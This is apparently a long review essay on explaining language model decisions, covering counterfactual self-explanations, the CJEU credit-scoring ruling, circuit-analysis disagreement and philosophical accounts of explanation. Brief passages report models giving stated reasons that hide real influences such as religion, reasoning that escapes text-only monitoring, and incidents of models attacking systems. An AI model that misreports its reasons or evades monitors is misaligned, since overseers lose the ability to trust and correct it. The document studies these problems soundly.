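A model can also explain an answer by proposing a change to the input that would reverse it. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) tested this with ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*. In one task, a model classified a film review as positive or negative, then edited the review as little as possible to reverse its verdict. The team then gave the model the edited review and checked whether the verdict had changed.

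The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Larger models also more often edited passages that people had marked as important. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at locating the evidence behind their decisions.

However, a model could succeed with general knowledge of reviews and little self-knowledge, since replacing "wonderful" with "dreadful" would change almost any reader's verdict. A better test would use cases where models disagree and check whether each model can find an edit that changes its own answer but not the others'.

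The study also shows that an explanation can become more plausible while becoming less faithful. When the team told the models to identify the key evidence before editing, the edits became smaller and matched the human markings better, but changed the models' answers less often.

### Judging explanations by their use

In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) propose judging self-explanations by whether they help people make better decisions and act on them. A model could put a technical explanation into plain language, or give a doctor the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the choice to the doctor. Researchers would then measure whether users made fewer harmful mistakes than without the explanations. This is an opinion paper, and the team has not yet run such experiments.

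They argue, in part, that common tests of faithfulness are unreliable. A model can give different answers to the same prompt, or change its answer because of a missing comma, so a single changed answer proves little. CHIVE reduces both problems by collecting 30 responses to each prompt and checking that another agent can reproduce the effect with its own wording.

Herrewijnen and colleagues say usefulness is "not a substitute" for faithfulness, because nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. This reason is too strict for some of their own examples. A doctor can check arguments for a diagnosis against the patient's record, whether or not those arguments influenced the model.

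Researchers can run predictive tests without knowing a model's true reasons. But if these tests replaced faithfulness altogether, the verdict on an explanation would depend on who read it. A true explanation would score zero with a reader who could already predict the model perfectly. The verdict would also depend on which changes the testers happened to try. GPT-5.2's principle of not taking active measures could have passed a test that didn't swap the men and women.

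Predicting a model's answers is also different from predicting the effects of changing the model, as the clock and pizza networks showed. A user who knows that the parameter names "max" and "min" lead Gemma to make the mistake can avoid it by renaming them, but a developer who wants to correct the model without retraining it would need to know which weights to change.

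## A refused phone contract and the legal right to an explanation

Explanations that show what would have changed an answer also have a place in European law. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on what a company must tell a person about an automated decision that went against them. The system in this case, C-203/22, calculated a credit score from a formula. But the ruling interprets a general right, so it would also matter if a language model made such a decision.

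### A score that contradicted its explanation

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer whom the court papers call CK. It relied on an automated credit assessment by a company that is now part of Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK asked the data protection authority for the logic behind the assessment, and the authority ordered the company to provide it. The company challenged the order. In 2019, an Austrian court found that the company had broken the law by neither explaining the logic properly nor giving good reasons why it couldn't.

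The company had told CK that the score gave equal weight to certain sociodemographic data, according to extracts from the judgment published on datenrecht.ch, a Swiss legal site. It had also given CK a very high credit rating, which made no sense as a reason for the refusal. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, his advisory opinion to the judges, Advocate General Richard de la Tour (2024) noted that the information did not seem to match the profile the company had actually generated. The explanation was therefore probably false as well as too short.

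The City of Vienna nevertheless refused to enforce the 2019 decision, saying that the company had already given enough information. CK challenged the refusal in the city's administrative court, the Verwaltungsgericht Wien (2022), which appointed an expert. The expert described a system that turns each fact about a person, such as date of birth, address or sex, into a number and combines the numbers in a formula.

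Suppose the formula averages three numbers and the pass mark is 0.5. A person with 0.8 for age, 0.2 for address and 0.35 for a third factor scores 0.45 and fails. If a different address had raised the second number to 0.4, the score would have been about 0.52 and the person would have passed.

The expert wanted the company to disclose the formula, the rules that turn facts into numbers, and the points at which a different fact would have produced a different number. The company would also have to document at least 25 other people's scores, as a check that this was the real formula. If doubts remained, an expert would get access to the computer systems. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much of this CK could demand.

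### What the Court requires

The right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Companies may still make them in some cases, for instance when a contract requires it or the person has explicitly consented. The person can then give their own view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15(1)(h) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and Article 12 requires that information to be concise and intelligible.

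A scoring company can't avoid these rules just because another company makes the final decision. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding on a contract.

The CJEU's press release on CK's case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), summarises the standard. The company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. The explanation must therefore have both of the properties that Jacovi and Goldberg separated. It has to be faithful to what the system did and make sense to someone without technical training.

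A perfectly faithful formula can still fail the second requirement. The Court ruled that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. The company must still find a way to explain the result, even when the process is complex.

The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. In the invented example, the company could say that CK's address lowered the score and that an address in the next band would have been enough to pass. CK could then check whether the company had the right address and argue that an address is an unfair reason for refusing a phone contract. The Court left the Vienna court to decide whether such information would be sufficient in CK's case.

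Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), reads the ruling as setting a high standard. In a letter to the financial services industry, it warned that a general description of how scoring works would probably not be enough and that the answer must address the individual case. It added that it can fine companies that fail to comply.

The judges said less than the Advocate General, Richard de la Tour, about how a person could check the explanation. He wanted the information to be complete enough for the person to verify a causal link between the method and the result. The judges' phrase "actually applied" suggests a similar aim, but CK could hardly confirm from a description alone that the company had used the method described.

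### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet argued that its algorithm was a trade secret. Austrian law generally denied people access to information if disclosing it would endanger a business secret. The Court ruled that EU law does not allow such a general exclusion.

If a company believes that the required information contains trade secrets or other people's protected data, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the applicant may see. An official might therefore examine a formula that the applicant never receives. The official could also check an explanation against the real system without making the system public.

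### Similar duties in the AI Act and in US credit law

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act applies even when a human makes the final decision, so it covers some decisions that the GDPR does not. It entitles people to an explanation of a high-risk AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. Leaseurope, which represents the European leasing industry, notes that systems for judging people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

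It is not entirely clear when people can start relying on Article 86. An amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the main rules for high-risk systems of this kind from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. According to the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it seems to have applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections, so a lender could argue that the right has no practical effect until December 2027. The postponement does not affect the GDPR right.

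In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B require lenders to give refused applicants the specific main reasons for the refusal, or to tell them they can ask for these reasons. A lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary on the regulation says that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered, and that listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took the view that using a complex algorithm does not excuse a lender from this duty. The circular was only guidance, but the duty is in the Act and the regulation.

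The American duty covers human decisions as well as automated ones, but it requires less detail. A lender may give "length of residence" as a reason without saying whether the period was too short or how much longer it should have been. To find the main reasons in a scoring system, a lender can use a method suggested in the commentary, which is to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed, and report the factors with the largest shortfalls. This works for a formula with separate points for each factor, but a language model has no such points.

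### If a language model had refused the contract

Suppose the operator gave each application to a language model and automatically followed its answer. CK would have the same right to an explanation. The company could offer the model's weights, the model's stated reasons, a set of tested changes to the application, or a circuit.

The weights would fail as an explanation for the same reason as the formula, and much more clearly, because no applicant could learn from billions of numbers how the model had used their address. An authority could still use the weights to run the model and check another explanation.

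The model's stated reasons would be easy to read, but to meet the Court's standard, the company would need evidence that they were the real reasons. It could change each detail they cite in the application and see whether the decision changed. It would also have to look for influences missing from those reasons, such as religion in the loan decisions that Arcuschin and colleagues studied. An applicant there who received only the written reasons would have contested their debt ratio instead of the influence of religion. Without such tests, a company that passed on the model's reasons could give an applicant an explanation that did not match the decision, as Dun & Bradstreet did with CK.

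Testing changes to the application comes closest to what the Court suggested. If the model refuses the original application in 27 of 30 runs, but in only 3 of 30 when the applicant's monthly income is €300 higher, the company could say that the higher income would probably have led to a contract. It would need to test the same version of the model with the same instructions, and tell the applicant which other data the model had received. If the model refused the unchanged application in only half of the runs, the company should also admit that the refusal was partly due to chance.

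Changing one detail at a time can miss a cause. If a low income and a recent change of address are each enough for a refusal, changing only one of them still leads to a refusal, so neither seems to have mattered. Testing every combination quickly comes to require many runs. Ten details with two possible values each give 1,024 versions of the application, or 30,720 runs at 30 runs per version.

Testing changes to a single application can also miss small influences. The average effect of religion in those loan decisions was too small for 30 runs of one application to detect reliably. To claim that religion played no part, a company would need to compare decisions on thousands of applications as well as test the individual case. Even so, tested changes are the most realistic of the four options, because the company can use them with any model it can run and the applicant can understand the result.

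A circuit could in principle describe the procedure "actually applied" more directly than tested changes, since it describes steps inside the model. The company would have to translate the circuit into a short account of which data the model used and how, because the Court also rejected detailed lists of steps. The company would also need to show that changing the circuit's parts in the full model changed this decision as predicted, and that personal data outside the circuit had not affected the decision. Because many circuits can fit a model equally well, the company would need to know whether another competent analyst would have reached the same conclusion.

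### Would a second analyst find the same circuit?

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how often analysts using different but defensible methods would disagree. The study used GPT-2 small and a standard task for circuit research, in which the model should complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The study represented the model with 32,491 connections.

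An analyst searching for a circuit has to make choices such as how to remove connections, how to measure the damage and how much damage to accept. Mahale varied seven such choices, using only options from published software, and fixed the plan before running the main experiment. One search method did not run, which left 15,840 combinations. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the chosen threshold.

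A fixed program then turned each circuit into a simple statement of the kind a company might put in its technical documentation. The statement gave the part of the model where most of the circuit lay (early, middle or late layers) and whether the circuit was small, medium or large. Mahale measured disagreement by the flip rate, the chance that two randomly chosen analyses lead to different statements:

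flip rate = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

Here N is the number of analyses and n is the number that lead to a particular statement. If three of five analyses lead to "early layers" and two lead to "late layers", 6 of the 10 possible pairs differ, so the flip rate is 60%.

The flip rate in the study was 73.2%. The most common statement, that the circuit was large and mainly in the early layers, came from 41.1% of the analyses, and the next most common, that it was small and mainly in the late layers, came from 28.5%. Mahale proposes that a statement should count as fit to file only if at least 80%, 90% or 95% of defensible analyses support it, depending on how strict the authority is. No statement in the study reached even 80%.

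Making all analysts agree on one choice did not solve the problem:

| What the two analyses have in common | Chance that their statements differ |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 73.2% |
| The random sample of prompts | 73.1% |
| The search method | 70.2% |
| The way of removing connections | 70.1% |
| The measure of damage | 59.4% |
| The size of the circuit | 27.5% |

Circuit size makes the biggest difference, but an authority can't standardise it as easily as a method because it is a result of the analysis. Even among circuits of the same size, and with size left out of the statement, 27.1% of pairs differed on where in the model the circuit was.

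The median pair of circuits also shared only 4% of their connections. This would be less worrying if the circuits did the same job, as Makou and colleagues had found of different circuits in Pythia models. But Mahale's circuits did not seem interchangeable, because they got the same prompts right hardly more often than chance would predict.

These numbers probably overstate how much careful analysts would disagree, because they include circuits that few researchers would present. About a third of the circuits had only ten connections, and circuits of the smallest size were right about 51% of the time, roughly the same as guessing between the two names. Such circuits could pass the threshold because many of the analyses measured how much damage removing the circuit did, not how well the circuit worked alone.

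Larger circuits were more accurate, but using them does not solve the method's problem. All the circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections led to the same statement, and so did random selections of the same sizes, so this agreement is not evidence of how the model works. At a fixed size, circuits disagreed less than random selections, which had a flip rate of 42.3%, so the search had found some real structure.

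The study covers one small model and one task. Mahale planned to repeat it on Pythia-160m but had not done so when the paper appeared. Nobody knows whether circuits in a large model that assesses credit would be more or less stable.

### What an authority could do with a circuit

The AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk systems to document "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms", but does not require them to use circuits. For credit assessment, this duty has been postponed to December 2027, which leaves time to decide what the documentation should include.

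Mahale suggests that a company list the analysis choices that a competent person could defend, publish the program that turns circuits into statements, and report what share of the analyses support its own statement. An authority would then not have to decide which method was right. A company would also find it harder to try many methods and file only the circuit that suited it.

The list of choices could be disputed, since a company could exclude inconvenient methods or include many near-duplicates of a favourable one. Agreement between methods also doesn't prove that a statement is true, because they could all miss the same backup mechanism.

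CK would learn little from a circuit's location in a model. Mahale also produced statements for the person affected, which name the part of the input that the circuit mainly uses. Even in the simplest version, which allowed only two statements, 39.5% of pairs of analyses produced different statements, and 72.9% of analyses produced the more common one. An authority that received such a statement about a credit application could test it by changing the part it names and running the model again.

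## What kind of explanation each case gives

A regulator who asks why a model refused an application, a researcher who asks how a network adds, and a user who asks a model to explain its answer may each need a different kind of explanation. Philosophers have proposed several accounts of what makes an answer explanatory, mostly with physics, biology or human action in mind, but their disagreements recur in the cases about language models.

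### Deriving the output from the weights

Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim gave the classic account of explanation in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948). In their view, to explain an event is to deduce that it happened from true premises that include at least one general law. Suppose a flagpole is 10 metres high and the sun stands 45° above the horizon. Light travels in straight lines, so the shadow on level ground must be 10 metres long. Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that explanations and predictions have the same logical form.

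The account of modular addition is the closest match among the cases. A reader can deduce from the cosine formula and the network's five frequencies that the network will answer 7 when asked to add 100 and 20 modulo 113.

But a valid deduction can fail to explain. The sun's angle and a 10-metre shadow imply that a flagpole is 10 metres tall, yet the shadow does not explain the pole's height. Philosophers usually credit this kind of counterexample to Sylvain Bromberger. Explanations of the networks face a related problem. The clock and pizza procedures both imply the right answer to every sum, so deducing the answer can't establish which procedure a network uses.

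A complete list of a model's weights meets Hempel and Oppenheim's standard for explanation well. The weights and architecture serve as the law, the prompt supplies the particular facts, and the probabilities follow by arithmetic. Yet the list doesn't give anyone an understanding of the model. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls the study of neural networks a "strange science" for this reason. Interpretability researchers already have the mathematics behind what they observe, which natural scientists have to look for, but they need experiments to make sense of it.

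Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect understanding with compression, as when one formula replaces a table of 12,769 sums. But compression can't be enough for understanding, because a model's weights are far shorter than a list of its outputs for every possible prompt. They accept this point and note that a zip file is not obviously easier to understand than the original.

The weights also contain information about alternatives, since anyone with enough compute can change the prompt or a weight and run the model again. But a person can't tell from reading the weights which few of them mattered for "Austin", or predict the effect of a change without running the model.

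Whether the weights explain anything depends on what we mean by an explanation. Some philosophers, including Wesley Salmon, hold that explanations are the causal processes themselves. On that view, the computation explains the output even if nobody understands it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly argue that a trained model contains an ideal explanation of its own behaviour, and that a human explanation is faithful if its intermediate steps match the model's. But if an explanation has to give someone understanding, the weights alone explain almost nothing. We still need them to check the explanations that do give understanding.

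### What would have made a difference

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), James Woodward ties explanation to questions about what would have happened if things had been different. One factor causes another if some intervention on the first would change the second, provided the intervention affects the second only through the first. This solves the flagpole problem, because sawing off part of the pole shortens the shadow, but lengthening the shadow with a lower lamp doesn't change the pole.

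The randomNum mistake fits this account well. Renaming the two parameters nearly eliminated the mistake without changing what the function computes. Asking Gemma to look for bugs also reduced the mistakes, but it gave the model a different task, so that result is weaker evidence of what caused them. Karvonen and colleagues' rule against edits that change two things at once is close to Woodward's condition.

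For Woodward, an explanation need not rest on a law without exceptions, so it can stand even though the mistake still appeared in 1 of 30 responses after the renaming. An experimenter can also change either the prompt or something inside the model. Replacing "Dallas" with "Oakland" and replacing the "Texas" features with "California" ones both identify causes of "Austin". Each lets us answer a different what-if question, and an explanation that covers both kinds of change is better than one that covers only the prompt.

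Changing one cause may have no effect when a backup cause remains, as when a low income and a recent move are each enough for a refusal. Woodward's remedy is to hold one factor at a different value while changing the other, here by testing a higher income on an application without the recent move. Braun and colleagues' demand that unneeded parts be removable in any combination serves a similar purpose, because a part may matter only when another is missing.

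### Parts, activities and their organisation

One can know what makes a difference without knowing how it does so. Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver address the question of how in *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000), where they describe a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they regularly lead from a starting condition to a finishing one. Rabiza applies their account to neural networks in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, treating neurons, connections and circuits as the entities and the operations they perform as the activities.

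In the circuit that closes quotation marks in Gao and colleagues' sparse model, the entities are the neurons, channels and attention head, and the activities include detecting the opening mark and copying its type. The organisation matters because the head uses one channel as its key and another as its value, and the same parts would not work if the two were swapped.

The explanation of 36 + 59 is less complete. Ayonrinde and Jaburi expect a mechanistic explanation to follow the causal chain from start to finish without gaps. The attribution graph has gaps because of its error terms and fixed attention proportions. Machamer, Darden and Craver would call such an account a mechanism sketch, a description with places still to fill in.

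*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses an example from neuroscience to show how an experiment can establish that a part matters without revealing what it does. Suddenly silencing one brain region in zebra finches disrupts their singing at once, but birds with permanent damage to that region recover their song. The sudden silencing had disturbed circuits further along, so the loss of song did not show that the region itself performed the missing function. Likewise, if removing a weight makes a language model produce nonsense, that does not by itself show what the weight does.

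Another of their examples concerns how parts work together. When researchers briefly silenced a planning area on one side of a mouse's brain, the area's activity soon recovered. When they silenced both sides, it did not recover before the mouse had to act. Either side could apparently keep the plan and restore it in the other. Disabling suspected backup mechanisms in a language model, first one at a time and then together, could provide similar evidence.

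Researchers can also test a mechanism by rebuilding it. Rabiza describes how an OpenAI team studied neurons that detect curves in images, worked out their algorithm and implemented it in a new network. Nanda and colleagues did something similar on a smaller scale when they replaced most of the addition network's neurons with a formula. Nobody has rebuilt the two paths for 36 + 59 in this way.

Even a well-tested mechanism might not be the only correct description. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) question the assumption that every network has one true set of parts. A biologist can study organs, cells or molecules without deciding which are the real components of an animal. On this view, it isn't necessarily a failure when a larger dictionary splits one feature into several.

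This tolerance makes sense for descriptions at different levels, since they can all be true together, but not for contradictory answers to the same question. Mahale's defensible analyses of one task gave contradictory answers about whether a circuit lay mainly in the early or the late layers.

### Why this answer and not another

The right explanation also depends on what the questioner is comparing. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen gives the example of asking why Adam ate the apple. The question could be why it was Adam and not Eve, why he ate an apple and not some other fruit, or why he ate it instead of throwing it away. Each version calls for a different answer.

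In *Contrastive Explanation* (1990), Peter Lipton added the condition that explaining why one thing happened instead of another requires a cause of the first that has no counterpart in the history of the second. Suppose Jones has paresis, a late complication of syphilis, and Smith does not. If Jones had syphilis and Smith did not, that explains the difference, even though most people with syphilis never develop paresis.

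Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one of two loan applications that differed only in a sentence about religion, and gave the debt-to-income ratio as its reason. The ratio may well have contributed to the rejection. But by Lipton's condition, it can't explain why the model approved the other application, because the ratio was the same in both.

The American method of comparing a refused applicant with people who only just passed explains the refusal by contrast. Such a comparison could have helped CK, who wanted to know why the operator had refused him when it accepted other customers, not why it checks credit at all.

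For van Fraassen, the context also determines what kind of factor counts as relevant. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that, without limits on relevance, almost any truth could explain any other. The Court of Justice supplied such a limit for automated decisions by requiring an account of the procedure "actually applied". A company can't meet that requirement by citing a factor that merely seems relevant to the applicant.

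### The nine cases side by side

| Case | Question answered | Main test passed | What is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer language model | Which connections affect predictions on average? | Removing the least effective 70% barely raises the loss | What the remaining 100 million or so do together |
| Modular addition | How does the network add any two numbers? | The frequencies fit all inputs and survive ablation | An agreed account of how it combines the angles |
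| Parameter decomposition | Which parts of the weights does a prediction need? | Exchanging two parts' outputs swaps "np" and "pd" | Computation that long adversarial searches expose |
| Sparse models | How does a circuit choose the next symbol? | It predicts the full model's mistakes on long lists | Whether dense models work the same way |
| 36 + 59 | Which steps led to 95? | Disrupting one path leaves the other mostly intact | Error terms and the causes of attention |
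| Hints and written reasoning | Which influences does the text omit? | Answers change when the hint changes | Influences that nobody thought to test |
| Activations put into words | What does an activation represent? | Some edited descriptions change answers as expected | Which sentences in a description are true |
| The coding mistake | Which words in the prompt cause it? | Renaming them nearly removes it | How the names mislead the model internally |
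| The phone contract | Which data led to the refusal, and how? | None, since the reasons given did not fit the refusal | The procedure the company actually applied |

The tests differ greatly in coverage. Researchers checked the addition network on every possible input, whereas swapping "np" and "pd" involved two parts in each of two matrices. The coding experiment covered one prompt, but it answers a user's practical question better than any of the accounts of weights would.

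### Reasons and causes

None of these accounts covers the ordinary practice of explaining an action by giving a reason for it. In *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), Donald Davidson argued that such explanations are causal too. A woman might have two reasons to visit her aunt, affection and the hope of an inheritance. If she goes only for the inheritance, her affection justifies the visit but doesn't explain it. Davidson held that the word "because" marks this difference, which lies in which reason caused the visit.

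By this standard, "carried the 1" does not explain Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer. Carrying is a good reason to believe that 36 + 59 is 95, but the tracing showed no sign that a carry helped produce the answer. GPT-5.2's principle against taking active measures also fails to explain its answer, since the model swerved when the men and women changed places.

Jonathan Dancy rejects the causal view in *Practical Reality* (2000). He holds that people act in light of considerations, such as that a friend is in trouble, and that we explain an action by identifying those considerations. Such an explanation isn't causal, and it can be correct even if the friend was fine.

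Dancy separates the considerations a person acted on from those the person merely recognised, although he doesn't think the difference is causal. So even though his account requires no internal event that matches the stated reason, someone defending Haiku's explanation would have to show that the model answered in the light of the carry. Experiments on what made a difference to the answer seem to be the only way to show this, so the dispute between Davidson and Dancy has little effect on how to test a model's reasons.

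Both philosophers were writing about agents with beliefs and aims. Williams and colleagues point out that whether language models have beliefs or intentions, or can make assertions in the relevant sense, is highly controversial. So a model's false self-explanation is not automatically a lie, since lying normally requires a speaker who does not believe the claim.

### Testimony, rationalisation or commitment

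People often accept testimony without checking it when the speaker is reliable and in a position to know. The best case for treating a model's stated reasons this way comes from reports that the model could not have inferred from the text. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes noticed an injected concept before it had affected the model's writing. The models that Plunkett and colleagues trained could report the randomly generated weights they placed on different factors when making choices.

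Yet Opus 4.1 failed in most trials, and training a model to report one kind of influence often did little to help it report another. So a model's reliability on one topic is weak evidence of its reliability on another. Doubts about whether models can assert anything matter less, because a reader can treat a reply like an instrument reading and check how often such replies are right, which is more cautious than taking a speaker's word.

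Davidson used "rationalization" for any explanation by reasons, but in everyday speech it means finding a respectable reason afterwards. Haiku's textbook explanation of its sum closely fits the everyday meaning. Mayne and colleagues found that another model's explanations were almost as useful for prediction, which also supports this reading.

A rationalisation can still justify an answer, but not all written reasoning is rationalisation. In the diagnoses that Bürger and colleagues studied, the model's chain of thought left out some influences on its answer, yet the model needed that reasoning to reach the right answer.

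The idea that stated reasons are commitments draws on Robert Brandom's *Making It Explicit* (1994). In Brandom's view, people who assert something take responsibility for defending it and what follows from it. If a model gives a high debt ratio as its reason for rejecting a loan application, we could hold it to rejecting similar applications with the same ratio. The advantage is that we don't have to look inside the model or settle what caused the first decision. Chen and colleagues' precision measure is, in effect, how often a model's other answers match what its stated reason implies.

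It is less clear who would bear the responsibility. A model usually doesn't remember its reasons in the next conversation and loses nothing by contradicting them, while a company does have something to lose. If the phone operator sent CK a model's reason as its own, he could demand that the operator apply the same rule to the next customer. But even if the operator promised to do so, CK still wouldn't know how it had decided his own case, which European law entitles him to know.

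For a user who cannot run experiments, treating the model's stated reasons as a commitment seems the safest of the three readings, because the user can test a commitment by asking further questions. Treating the reasons as testimony requires evidence that the model accurately reports the kind of influence they describe.

### Can a partly false explanation help?

All the accounts of a model's internal steps simplify, and some use a substitute that works differently from the original. Critics conclude that such methods only rationalise what the model does. In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022), Will Fleisher replies that scientists gain real understanding from idealised models that misrepresent their subject, so a substitute for a neural network can also give understanding even if it works differently from the network.

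The ideal gas law shows how this is possible. It relates a gas's pressure P, volume V and temperature T:

PV = nRT

Here n is the amount of gas and R is a constant. Halving the volume at a steady temperature doubles the pressure. The usual derivation falsely treats molecules as points that don't attract one another. For air in an ordinary room, the resulting error is well below 1%. Ignoring the attraction also makes it easier to see why pressure rises when the same molecules have less space.

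The two-path account of addition could be useful for the same reason. It leaves out much of the computation, but it correctly implies that an experimenter can disrupt one path and leave the other mostly intact.

However, the ideal gas law fails when a gas is about to condense, because condensation depends on the attraction between molecules, which the law ignores. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that simplified accounts of AI have a similar problem, because much of a model's complexity exists to handle unusual cases that no simple rule covers. An explanation that leaves out those cases would be least reliable where failures are most likely to be dangerous.

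Average measures of error can hide such omissions. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (Bushnaq, 2024) points out that a sparse autoencoder that captured only half or even a tenth of a model's features might raise the model's loss by just a small fraction of a nat. The six parts behind "her" are a more direct warning, because they predicted the word well on their own but not when combined with certain omitted parts.

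Fleisher's defence succeeds against the claim that a false model can never explain. But physicists know roughly when molecular attraction starts to matter, and they have better equations for those conditions. Interpretability researchers rarely have a comparable guide to where their simplifications fail. The addition network is an exception, because researchers can try every input.

### Is a complete mechanistic explanation possible?

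Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the assumption behind the most ambitious research the "Principle of Explanatory Optimism". Its strong form is that people can understand everything that matters for the behaviour of a system such as a neural network, given enough time, good explanations and suitable tools. Its weak form is that they can understand most of the important behaviour under the same conditions.

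The principle would fail if models relied heavily on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which affect what the model does but which nobody could translate into terms a person can understand. Merely unfamiliar concepts do not count, because people might learn them.

One experiment suggests that people can sometimes understand what an AI has learned. Been Kim of Google DeepMind had chess grandmasters study concepts from the chess program AlphaZero by solving puzzles, without any verbal explanation. They got better at the puzzles, and their comments suggested some explicit understanding, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026). It was hard to judge how complete that understanding was, and the players were among the best in the world at chess.

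Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no argument that the principle is true. They also restrict it to systems within some "explanatory complexity class", which they leave for others to define, so nobody can yet test it. They compare the principle to the way one general-purpose computer can simulate any other, but simulating a system does not require understanding it. With enough paper and time, a person could carry out every multiplication in a language model and still not know why it answered "Austin".

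Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could hold a complete explanation of an advanced model in mind. The model's weights fill terabytes, whereas a person can work with perhaps a paragraph at a time, or less than a kilobyte, so the explanation would have to be around a billion times shorter than the model. They argue that if this were possible, developers could probably have built a much simpler model in the first place.

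This argument is convincing when applied to a single short explanation of everything. It fits the field's best success, a network that adds modulo 113, because a few lines of ordinary code can do the same task and the network's 230,000 weights are far more than it needs. Nobody knows a short program for writing good English. But a complete explanation need not be short. No doctor can hold all of medicine in mind, but doctors can look up the part they need. It is harder to ensure that the parts remain correct when researchers combine them, and the parameter decomposition could not guarantee this under long adversarial searches.

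Hendrycks and Hiscott also compare models to weather systems, which meteorologists don't study molecule by molecule, and recommend starting from patterns spread across many neurons. Williams and colleagues reply that mechanisms exist at every level, so the search for them doesn't have to start with the smallest parts. This answers the charge of reductionism but not the practical complaint about results. In one of Hendrycks and Hiscott's examples, a team needed months to study one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, and the components the team found did worse when the task's format changed slightly.

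Hendrycks and Hiscott's 2025 judgement that interpretability had produced almost no returns now looks too harsh. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, for instance, used descriptions of activations to find the faulty training data behind Claude's replies in Russian. But those descriptions start from whole activation vectors and leave out the circuits, so this success supports the higher-level approach that Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer.

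Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, is much more hopeful about individual neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers had misread the best-known evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Cammarata thinks many apparently unrelated roles grew out of one another during training. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself". In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata examined the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately. About 90% of the sides had one main role, about 7% had two related roles, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained.

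Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers currently understand less than 0.01% of the top models' inner workings, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Researcher's Claim That AI Models May Be Easier* (2026). The two percentages do not necessarily conflict, because someone could label nearly every neuron and still know very little about how millions of them work together. Readable neurons would not remove all interference, since the misleading weight from "IN" to "utions" bypasses the neurons.

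Two proposals from 2026 would make it easier to say how much a result explains. *Explanation in an Emerging Science of Large Language Models* classifies explanations by level of organisation, mode of analysis, period covered and how widely they generalise. For example, the attribution graph for 36 + 59 describes features on a single prompt, while the work on grokking follows a whole network through training. Two teams could both be right if their explanations differ on one of these dimensions.

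Hu and colleagues focus more on the steps from evidence to conclusion. They want researchers to show that a model uses the information found in it, then work out what each part does with that information and how the parts depend on one another. They also recommend checking which findings hold across models and conditions, and whether neurons, features or circuits were the right things to study. Using a probe to read a carry from a model's activations completes very little of this sequence. The work on the quotation-mark circuit completes much more, but only for one task in one model. Both proposals would make it harder to present a partial explanation as complete, though neither settles whether a complete one is possible.

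The largest research teams have turned toward work that could be useful sooner. Neel Nanda and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that, by December 2025, Google DeepMind's team had moved from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems with more direct practical value. Jack Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026). The team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts, but it now prioritizes work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

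One reason Lindsey gives is that a complete account has proved hard to achieve, while translating activations into text is making progress. Another reason is urgency. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, so people who monitor only the text may miss more. Anthropic also needs to investigate incidents in which its models have behaved badly.

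The decision is evidence about what a well-funded team expects to achieve soon, and much weaker evidence about what is possible in principle. It also changes which kind of explanation the team needs. An investigator who asks what in the context led a model to attack a real system is looking for the factor that made the difference, and often doesn't need the full mechanism. But describing an activation does not by itself establish a cause, and Lindsey considers the new tools too unreliable to be a primary line of defence.
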